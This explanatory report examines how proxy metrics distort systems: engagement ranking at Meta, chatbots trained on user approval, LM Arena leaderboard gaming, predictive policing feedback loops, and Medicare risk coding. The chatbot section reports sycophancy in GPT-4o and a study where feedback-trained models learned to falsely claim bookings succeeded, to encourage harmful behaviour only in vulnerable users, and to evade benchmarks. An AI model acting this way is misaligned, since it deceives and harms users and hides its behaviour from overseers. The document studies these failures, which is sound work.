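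Another reason is that such experiments leave creators' behaviour largely unchanged. If a platform with 2 billion users gives 20,000 of them a chronological feed, a political party that has learned to write angry posts because they rank well has no reason to change its approach for 0.001% of users. The people with the chronological feed will still see those angry posts. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of reordering existing posts, but not the effect of encouraging people to write different ones.

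The Twitter audit has the same weakness. The tweets in its chronological timeline came from people who had learned what Twitter's algorithm rewarded, and users may have found those people's accounts through the algorithm. The audit could therefore underestimate the algorithm's total effect.

This also weakens Facebook's defence that it tested MSI before launch. If it gave the new ranking to a small group of users, publishers and parties would still have been writing for the old one. Even if run perfectly, such a test couldn't have revealed that a Polish party would later make 80% of its posts negative. Keeping a group of users on the old ranking for years, a method discussed later, would show longer-term effects on users but not how creators would behave if everyone had the new ranking.

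### Goals for time spent in the 2026 court cases

Lawsuits over alleged harm to young users have made public more evidence that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used time spent as a target. In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg wrote that his goal for 2016 was a 12% increase in the time users spent, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). An internal 2016 email named "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall company goal, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*.

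In a deposition played at a trial in New Mexico, Zuckerberg acknowledged that time spent had been a major engagement goal but said the company had turned to other metrics "sometime during 2017 and beyond", according to Fortune (2026). That timing is consistent with the move to MSI in January 2018. However, lawyers in Los Angeles produced a later document in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg replied that time spent was a proxy for Instagram's success against its competitors, according to KQ2. The two sides also argued about whether internal "milestones" for time spent counted as goals, according to Quartz.

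The documents are strong evidence that Meta once set targets for time spent, but weaker evidence that it continued to. They don't show how much those targets harmed users. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Meta and the other companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

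In the first of these cases to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict concerns one user's injuries, so it doesn't settle what engagement ranking does to the average user. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in early November, when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with the two plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 personal injury cases still pending that month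 against the four largest social media companies.

Meta's largest settlement over young users came on 26 August, during a federal trial in Oakland. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put its value at $17.1 billion, while The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys-general more than $18 billion. Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. Part of the settlement depends on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limiting daily screen time. If they do, Meta will have less reason to fear that teenagers who reach its limit will switch to a competitor's app.

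## What happens when chatbots are trained and judged on users' approval?

Social media companies mostly infer what people value from what they click and watch, but chatbot companies can also ask users directly. A chatbot may show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, or show two answers and let the user pick the one they prefer. Developers use these ratings and choices as a proxy for how much the chatbot helped.

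Users know things a paid reviewer doesn't, such as what they were trying to do. But they often rate a response before trying its advice, and most people enjoy hearing that they are right. A model trained on their approval may therefore learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

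OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring every response. The signals cover questions such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one update. The April update changed how the model used user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

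Changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can reply frankly or with flattery. The frank reply scores 0.2 higher on the primary signal, while the flattering one scores higher on the thumbs signal. The total reward is a weighted average of the two.

| Version | Weight of thumbs signal | Flattery's lead on thumbs | Frank reply's lead in total reward |
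|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 0.3 | +0.100 |
| More weight on thumbs | 35% | 0.3 | +0.025 |
| Memory makes the flattery more personal | 20% | 0.5 | +0.060 |
| Both changes | 35% | 0.5 | −0.045 |

Training favours the frank reply after either change alone, but flattery after both.

OpenAI then reviewed the combined update. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable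 evaluations and A/B results, despite the testers' impressions.

The A/B test metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data OpenAI had just added as a reward signal, so the tests weren't an independent check.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

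In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with advice that pleases users at first but disappoints them a week later, though it would do less about flattery that users enjoy for months.

In its later account, OpenAI promised broader changes to its launch process. It would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

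### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the April update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

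By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had begun tracking usage in early 2023. Nick Turley, later the head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why it mattered how many people used a research demo.

The two accounts differ over what the testers said. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If these employees are right, at least some staff had identified the problem before launch. OpenAI's account doesn't mention this.

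OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately after the launch. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The public disliked the model even though it had done so well in testing, possibly because a compliment can please someone in a single conversation but become absurd once everybody compares theirs. The people who complained may also have been unlike the average user.

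The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company can easily miss this kind of gradual drift in A/B tests. If each update is slightly more flattering than the last, and the company compares it only with that one, it sees a series of small gains in approval and never measures the total change.

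According to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a signal distilled from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. People involved in the training said the method was called LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization". Versions trained heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they raised the number of daily users, which staff could see on dashboards. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

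### Which roles did approval play?

The help desk in the earlier example used one number for everything. OpenAI used several related measures, and the evidence for each role varies:

| Measure | Training label | Used to judge updates | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Confirmed by OpenAI | Confirmed by OpenAI | Not reported |
| Choices between two answers | Reported by the Journal | Confirmed by OpenAI | Top place on a public leaderboard, according to a memo by Altman |
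| Return visits and active users | Not reported | OpenAI confirms "usage patterns"; employees specify daily returns | Reported by both newspapers |

The clearest targets are for user numbers. In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI missed its target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

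The claim that approval and return visits acted as incentives is partly an inference. OpenAI earns more when more people use ChatGPT and pay for it, so the company gains from anything that brings users back. But neither newspaper reports that staff pay depended on approval or return visits.

There is also no evidence that OpenAI trained a model directly on return visits. Return visits could still have shaped ChatGPT, because launching whichever version has the best return rate favours any trait that brings people back.

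OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the measure, saying that return visits matter to the company because they are a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. This is reasonable, since someone who got bad tax advice is less likely to ask it about tax again, so return visits can reflect consequences that a thumbs-up misses. They are a less reliable guide when people come back for company or reassurance. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't establish that it harmed them, but it does mean that frequent use isn't always a sign of benefit.

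### How flattering answers affect people

Return visits are a good proxy only if people prefer the chatbot that serves them better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do when the chatbot gives advice about personal conflicts.

The researchers first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had decided that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong, but the models disagreed in 51% of cases.

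That second result is weaker evidence of a bias towards the user than it seems, because the forum had blamed every one of these users. Any mistake by a model therefore counted in the user's favour, and a model that answered at random would have cleared about half of them. The comparison with human advisers is better evidence, although it depends on the norms of American columnists and popular Reddit comments.

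Two preregistered experiments then measured the effects. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model either to treat the person's actions as justified or to treat them as unjustified. The table shows how the average ratings from people with the sycophantic model differed from those of the other group:

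| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

The last four rows resemble the measures a chatbot company collects, and the sycophantic model does better on all of them. User comments wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem either, because people mentioned the model's objectivity or fairness about equally often in both groups.

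The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared the flattering model with one the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, rather than with a balanced one. The differences therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and a model that weighed both sides might have scored as well as the flattering model. Also, the researchers asked people what they intended to do straight after the conversation, but didn't follow up to see whether they apologised.

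### Training on simulated users

Cheng and colleagues instructed their model to be sycophantic, so they didn't test whether training on approval produces such behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, months before the GPT-4o update.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model determined how favourably each user would react. The researchers then collected the conversations with especially good or bad feedback and trained the model to make responses like the good ones more likely. The training method, called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it needs only a good or bad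 mark on each response, not a comparison between two responses to the same message.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drug use or violence. They approved when it supported these temptations, so it learned to encourage them. These behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training, and larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family also became more harmful.

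The researchers then made the users more realistic by having only a small minority reward harmful answers. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged only them, and still gave everyone else good advice. It did this even when those details didn't identify them as gullible.

Suppose that 98 out of 100 users approve of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 100 by giving sound advice to the 98 and harmful encouragement to the other two. On a dashboard, approval rises only from 98% to 100%, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

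Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Scores often barely moved, even when every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. In the therapy-like setting, when only 2% of users rewarded it, the trained model scored the same as the original. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests address the failure of April 2025, when its model flattered almost everyone, but they may not detect a model that behaves badly only with certain people.

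Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of it, though it improved benchmark scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

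The researchers wrote the rules for the simulated users' feedback, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward bad advice. They argue that such rewards matter even if very few people give them. Some forms of gaming don't require susceptible users, since nobody can mark down a false booking confirmation while the error is hidden. An important difference between users and paid reviewers is that a chatbot often has a good deal of information about the user but usually none about the reviewer.

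In a sample of ChatGPT conversations analysed after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Some doctors think a chatbot's constant agreement can trigger or worsen such crises. Others, including OpenAI, say it remains unclear how much AI contributes to them. There is no evidence that ChatGPT learned to single out vulnerable people as Williams and colleagues' model did.

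### When programmers accept a suggestion

A coding assistant proposes the next few lines of a program, and the programmer's choice to accept or reject them is another measure of approval. Acceptance is a tempting training label because it arrives within seconds and reflects whether the programmer chose to use the code.

An assistant rewarded for its acceptance rate can score well by offering only obvious completions, such as a closing bracket, while one rewarded for the number of acceptances can score well by interrupting constantly. A compromise is to give *a* points for an accepted suggestion, subtract *b* for a rejected one and give zero for making none. A suggestion with probability *p* of acceptance is then worth *ap* − *b*(1 − *p*) on average, so the assistant should make a suggestion only when *p* is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, that threshold is one in three.

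This formula solves the problem of interruptions but not of bad code. A programmer in a hurry may accept a suggestion that looks right but contains a subtle error, and it will still be labeled a success. A developer can check later whether the program passed its tests or whether the programmer deleted the suggestion an hour afterwards, but there is no comparable test for personal advice, such as advice about a quarrel with a sister.

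### A leaderboard built on preferences

Public rankings of chatbots also use people's preferences. On Chatbot Arena, now known as LM Arena, anyone can enter a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength π and assumes that chatbot *i* beats chatbot *j* with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). A chatbot therefore earns more credit for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one.

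The leaderboard seemed hard to game when it opened in 2023 because users can ask anything. It soon became the standard public comparison. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that developers could gain an advantage by choosing which versions to publish and by training on the site's data. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

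The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. With margins of that size, the regressional effect described earlier would make the best of 27 identical copies score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ, so a company can choose the one whose style voters like best.

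LMArena objected to several of the paper's claims, including one that private testing could raise a score by 100 points or more. The paper's figures for its simulation are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that any selection bias vanishes rapidly as new votes arrive. That is a good answer to the problem of luck, because a lucky score will fall once new voters judge the published version. But a version that Meta picked because voters like its style will keep its advantage.

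After Llama 4's release, LM Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LM Arena then added the version Meta had released to the public. By September 2025, its policy was to list only generally available models.

The leaderboard also supplies training data. A company that runs its own model on the site sees every question the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. The site, Arena, replied that open models' share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper counts open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which received 8.9%. Together,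 the two groups received 38.6%.

Past questions are useful because people repeat them. Of the questions from December 2024 that Singh and colleagues examined, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit of such data, they trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters in the same way, changing only the share of training data that came from the leaderboard. They then tested each version on questions drawn from the site and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

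| Share of leaderboard data | Win rate against a Llama model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of one test. But the model may also have improved at conversation, which MMLU doesn't measure. The gain may also partly reflect GPT-4o's preferences, since it judged the contests in place of human voters.

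LM Arena said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is correct if the goal is to give people what they prefer, as it may be when they choose between two poems. But preference is only a proxy when the goal is a correct diagnosis or good advice about a quarrel. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants preferred the model that made them less willing to apologise.

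When OpenAI put an anonymous version of GPT-4o on LM Arena, the model did far better than staff had expected from its science and reasoning results, according to the Journal report in Low. Because the company's internal "win rate" came from similar side-by-side tests, a high place on the leaderboard confirmed only that people liked the answers.

### After the rollback

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users disliked the new model's colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In his October message about the competitive threat, Turley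 said that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The switch to GPT-5 probably improved the outcome but made the company's proxies look worse.

OpenAI continued to use approval data. In December 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 ahead on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". As an example, he said OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". According to the Journal, he believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now benefit from using them. OpenAI says it has adjusted its training so that user feedback doesn't have too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

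## What do policing and health insurance show about these loops?

Police forces and private health insurers both produce the records by which others judge or pay them. A police force counts the crimes it is supposed to reduce, and an insurer in the US Medicare programme reports the diagnoses that determine its revenue. Both kinds of record are inputs to models used to decide where to send patrols and how much to pay insurers. Because taxpayers fund both services, inspectors and researchers have been able to examine these records more closely than they usually can a technology company's.

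### How a crime gets into the records

Officers discover some crimes themselves, such as a drug deal they see on patrol, so records of these crimes depend on where officers go. Victims and witnesses report other crimes, and the police then decide whether to record them. Recorded crime therefore reflects patrol routes and recording decisions as well as the crimes committed.

Suppose people report 10,000 crimes a year to a police force, which records 81% of them. If the force receives the same number of reports the next year but records only 77%, recorded crime falls by 4.9%. A force with a target of cutting crime by 5% would have almost met it, although the amount of crime had not changed.

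The 81% figure comes from HMIC, the police inspectorate, which examined all 43 forces in England and Wales in 2013 and 2014. Its auditors went through incident logs and listened to calls, then compared the crimes that forces should have recorded with those they had. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) estimates that forces recorded 81% of the crimes people reported to them and missed the other 19%, or more than 800,000 a year. They missed 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences, but only 11% of burglaries. Forces also cancelled some crime records on the grounds that no crime had happened. Inspectors reviewed 1,077 cancelled rape records and found that forces had cancelled 220 of them wrongly.

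Inspectors looked for proof that staff had manipulated records to meet targets, and found relatively little. Many officers alleged such manipulation in a survey, but none came forward with firm evidence. Several forces admitted that pressure to perform had affected recording in the past, and that chasing targets as ends in themselves had distorted decisions. In the survey of over 17,000 officers and staff, 39% of those who made recording decisions reported performance and other pressures, according to Public Sector Executive. Some of this pressure came from crime-reduction targets set by middle managers, according to a news story archived by News Sniffer.

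HMIC blamed most of the failures on poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. Nearly all the errors lowered the crime count. A crime-reduction target would encourage such errors, but neglect also produces them, for example when an officer forgets to file a report. Forces put 96% of recorded crimes in the right category, so they weren't commonly disguising serious crimes as minor ones. The inspection is therefore strong evidence that the records were wrong but much weaker evidence that targets were the main reason.

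Uneven crime recording can skew a model whatever its cause. If people report 1,000 violent crimes in one district and 1,000 burglaries in another, police recording at the national rates would log 670 crimes in the first district and 890 in the second. A model trained on those records would send more patrols to the second district. Improvements in recording can also distort the model's predictions. A force that went from recording 81% of reported crimes to recording all of them would show a 23% rise in recorded crime, even if the number of reports stayed the same.

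### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined the effect of patrol routes. They used data from Oakland, California, to study PredPol, a program that police use to predict where crime will occur.

Lum and Isaac first estimated where people used illegal drugs, and found that residents of every part of the city were about equally likely to use them. But in 2010, some neighbourhoods with more non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, according to the American Mathematical Society. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug-crime records, and found that it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

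The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, which often have aftershocks. It predicts the crime rate in an area as

μ + the sum of θω*e*^(−ω*t*) over past incidents

where μ is the area's background rate and *t* is the time since each incident. A new incident raises the prediction by θω, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. Over time, each incident adds θ to the number of crimes the algorithm expects. If θ is 0.3, ten extra records add three expected crimes, even if the police found those ten only because they were already patrolling the area.

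In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes discovered wherever the algorithm sent police. Its predictions moved further from the true pattern of drug use, and it kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods.

PredPol replied that it left drug crimes out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Others objected that the real system learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were also a version of the police's crime reports. But drug use rarely has a victim who calls the police, so officers probably initiate most drug records. The simulation demonstrates the loop for the type of crime most prone to it. The Markup (2021) points out that the simulation didn't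 use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force.

### Why a small difference can attract every patrol

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model predictive policing as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the area it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

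Let *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ be the numbers of balls, and λᴬ and λᴮ the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. The next ball added is black with probability

*n*ᴮλᴮ / (*n*ᴬλᴬ + *n*ᴮλᴮ)

If the two areas have equal crime rates, this probability equals B's current share of the balls. Nothing pulls that share towards 50%, so the process never corrects an early imbalance that arose by chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely.

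Now suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of their time in B. But B's share of new records depends on how often the officer already goes there:

| B's share of patrols | B's share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

B's share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, so its share of the urn keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol. The officer's observations are accurate, but the urn counts crimes without dividing them by the number of visits. The police stop collecting the data that would correct their mistake, as the bank did when it stopped lending to certain occupations.

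The theorem doesn't give a timescale for this. Without random variation, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour would need billions of years to give B 90% of the patrols, because each new record matters less as old ones accumulate. If 1% of the balls disappear every day, so that the urn mostly reflects recent crimes, the same change takes about six years. The change is faster when the areas differ more. In the researchers' simulation with Oakland data and the same 1% daily loss, the urn was sending nearly every patrol to one of two areas within 1,000 days, although that area's correct share was 56.7%.

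Reports from the public weaken the loop, because people can call the police from either area whether or not an officer is there. If the system weights reported and discovered crimes equally, the researchers' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the example above, close to the correct 52.4%. With rates of 10% and 30%, B gets 82%, although its correct share is 75%. These figures assume that reports reflect the true crime rate equally well in both areas and that the police record every report.

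The proposed correction is to discard some records of discovered crimes, with more discarded from the places police visit most. Suppose the officer goes to A on 900 of 1,000 days and to B on the other 100, and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. The officer discovers 90 crimes in A and ten in B. The police then randomly discard 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. Survey statisticians achieve the same result by giving less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample.

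A police force could do this without changing the prediction software, because the correction only filters the input. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected predictions were noisy but centred on the right shares. But the correction only adjusts for the number of visits. If officers make arrests in A for behaviour that they ignore in B, A will still appear to have more crime.

### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

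The best field evidence comes from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Patrol officers received a daily map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the other days. Officers weren't told which of the two had picked the boxes. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which are mostly crimes that victims report.

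*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) first reported the trial. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, then compared arrests. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were also similar. Inside the target boxes, arrests roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but those boxes also had more crime:

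| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

These results are evidence against a large immediate effect on whom police arrest, but they don't rule out a moderate effect inside the boxes. Across the three divisions, Black people made up 49% of the Black, Latino and white people arrested in the analysts' boxes and 56% in the algorithm's. In the researchers' test, this difference was compatible with chance, but there were so few arrests that the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

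The study used an analyst's map as its baseline rather than fair policing, so both maps could have led to biased arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. The Markup attributes the study to PredPol's founders, who therefore had an interest in the result.

The design also couldn't reveal a runaway loop. The two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, and crimes from both went into the same records, so any distortion caused by the algorithm's patrols could have affected both sets of maps. The experiment lasted five to eight months in each division, and its data came mostly from victims' reports, which weaken the loop. Brantingham and colleagues warn that a system trained on arrests or discretionary crimes could produce worse results.

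Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, another police-technology company, took over parts of its business.

### How Medicare pays for a diagnosis

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people. Its members can stay in traditional Medicare, which mostly pays doctors for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which receives a fixed amount per member. More than half now choose a private plan.

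A fixed payment per member would encourage Medicare Advantage plans to avoid sick people, so the government pays more for members with higher risk scores. The score depends on age, other demographic facts and recorded diagnoses. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, gives an example in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). In 2022 a plan would have received $8,010 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. If the plan also reported vascular disease, it would have received $11,630, whether or not it treated the disease.

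Plans therefore look for diagnoses by sending staff to assess members' health and by reviewing old medical records for conditions that doctors didn't report. These reviews increase payments for one in six members, according to KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*. Some of the added diagnoses are fraudulent and others are correct.

Even correct diagnoses can lead to overpayment, because the government fits the payment formula to the diagnoses and spending of people in traditional Medicare, where doctors have little financial reason to record every condition. For example, if 80 people cost $10,000 each and another 20 cost $15,000 each because they have a disease, the average cost is $11,000. If doctors record the disease in only ten of the 20, the other ten raise the average cost of the people who appear healthy to $10,556. The formula then pays $10,556 for everyone and another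 $4,444 for each recorded case, which gives the correct average of $11,000.

A private plan with 100 identical members finds all 20 cases. It receives an average of $11,444 per member, which is 4% too much, even though every diagnosis is correct.

### How large is the effect?

Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton used county-level data to study how risk scores change when people join private Medicare plans. According to MedPAC's summary of their 2020 paper, scores rose about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year and about 2% faster in the second.

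MedPAC estimates that risk scores for people in private plans were about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and it projects a gap of 10% for 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, cuts all private plans' scores by 5.9% to compensate. That would leave the scores about 4% too high in 2026, at a projected cost of $22 billion.

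Coding is only part of the difference in cost. MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on private plans' members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. It attributes $57 billion to favourable selection, meaning that people who join private plans tend to cost less than others with the same risk score. (The two parts add up to $79 billion because plans would otherwise have cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.)

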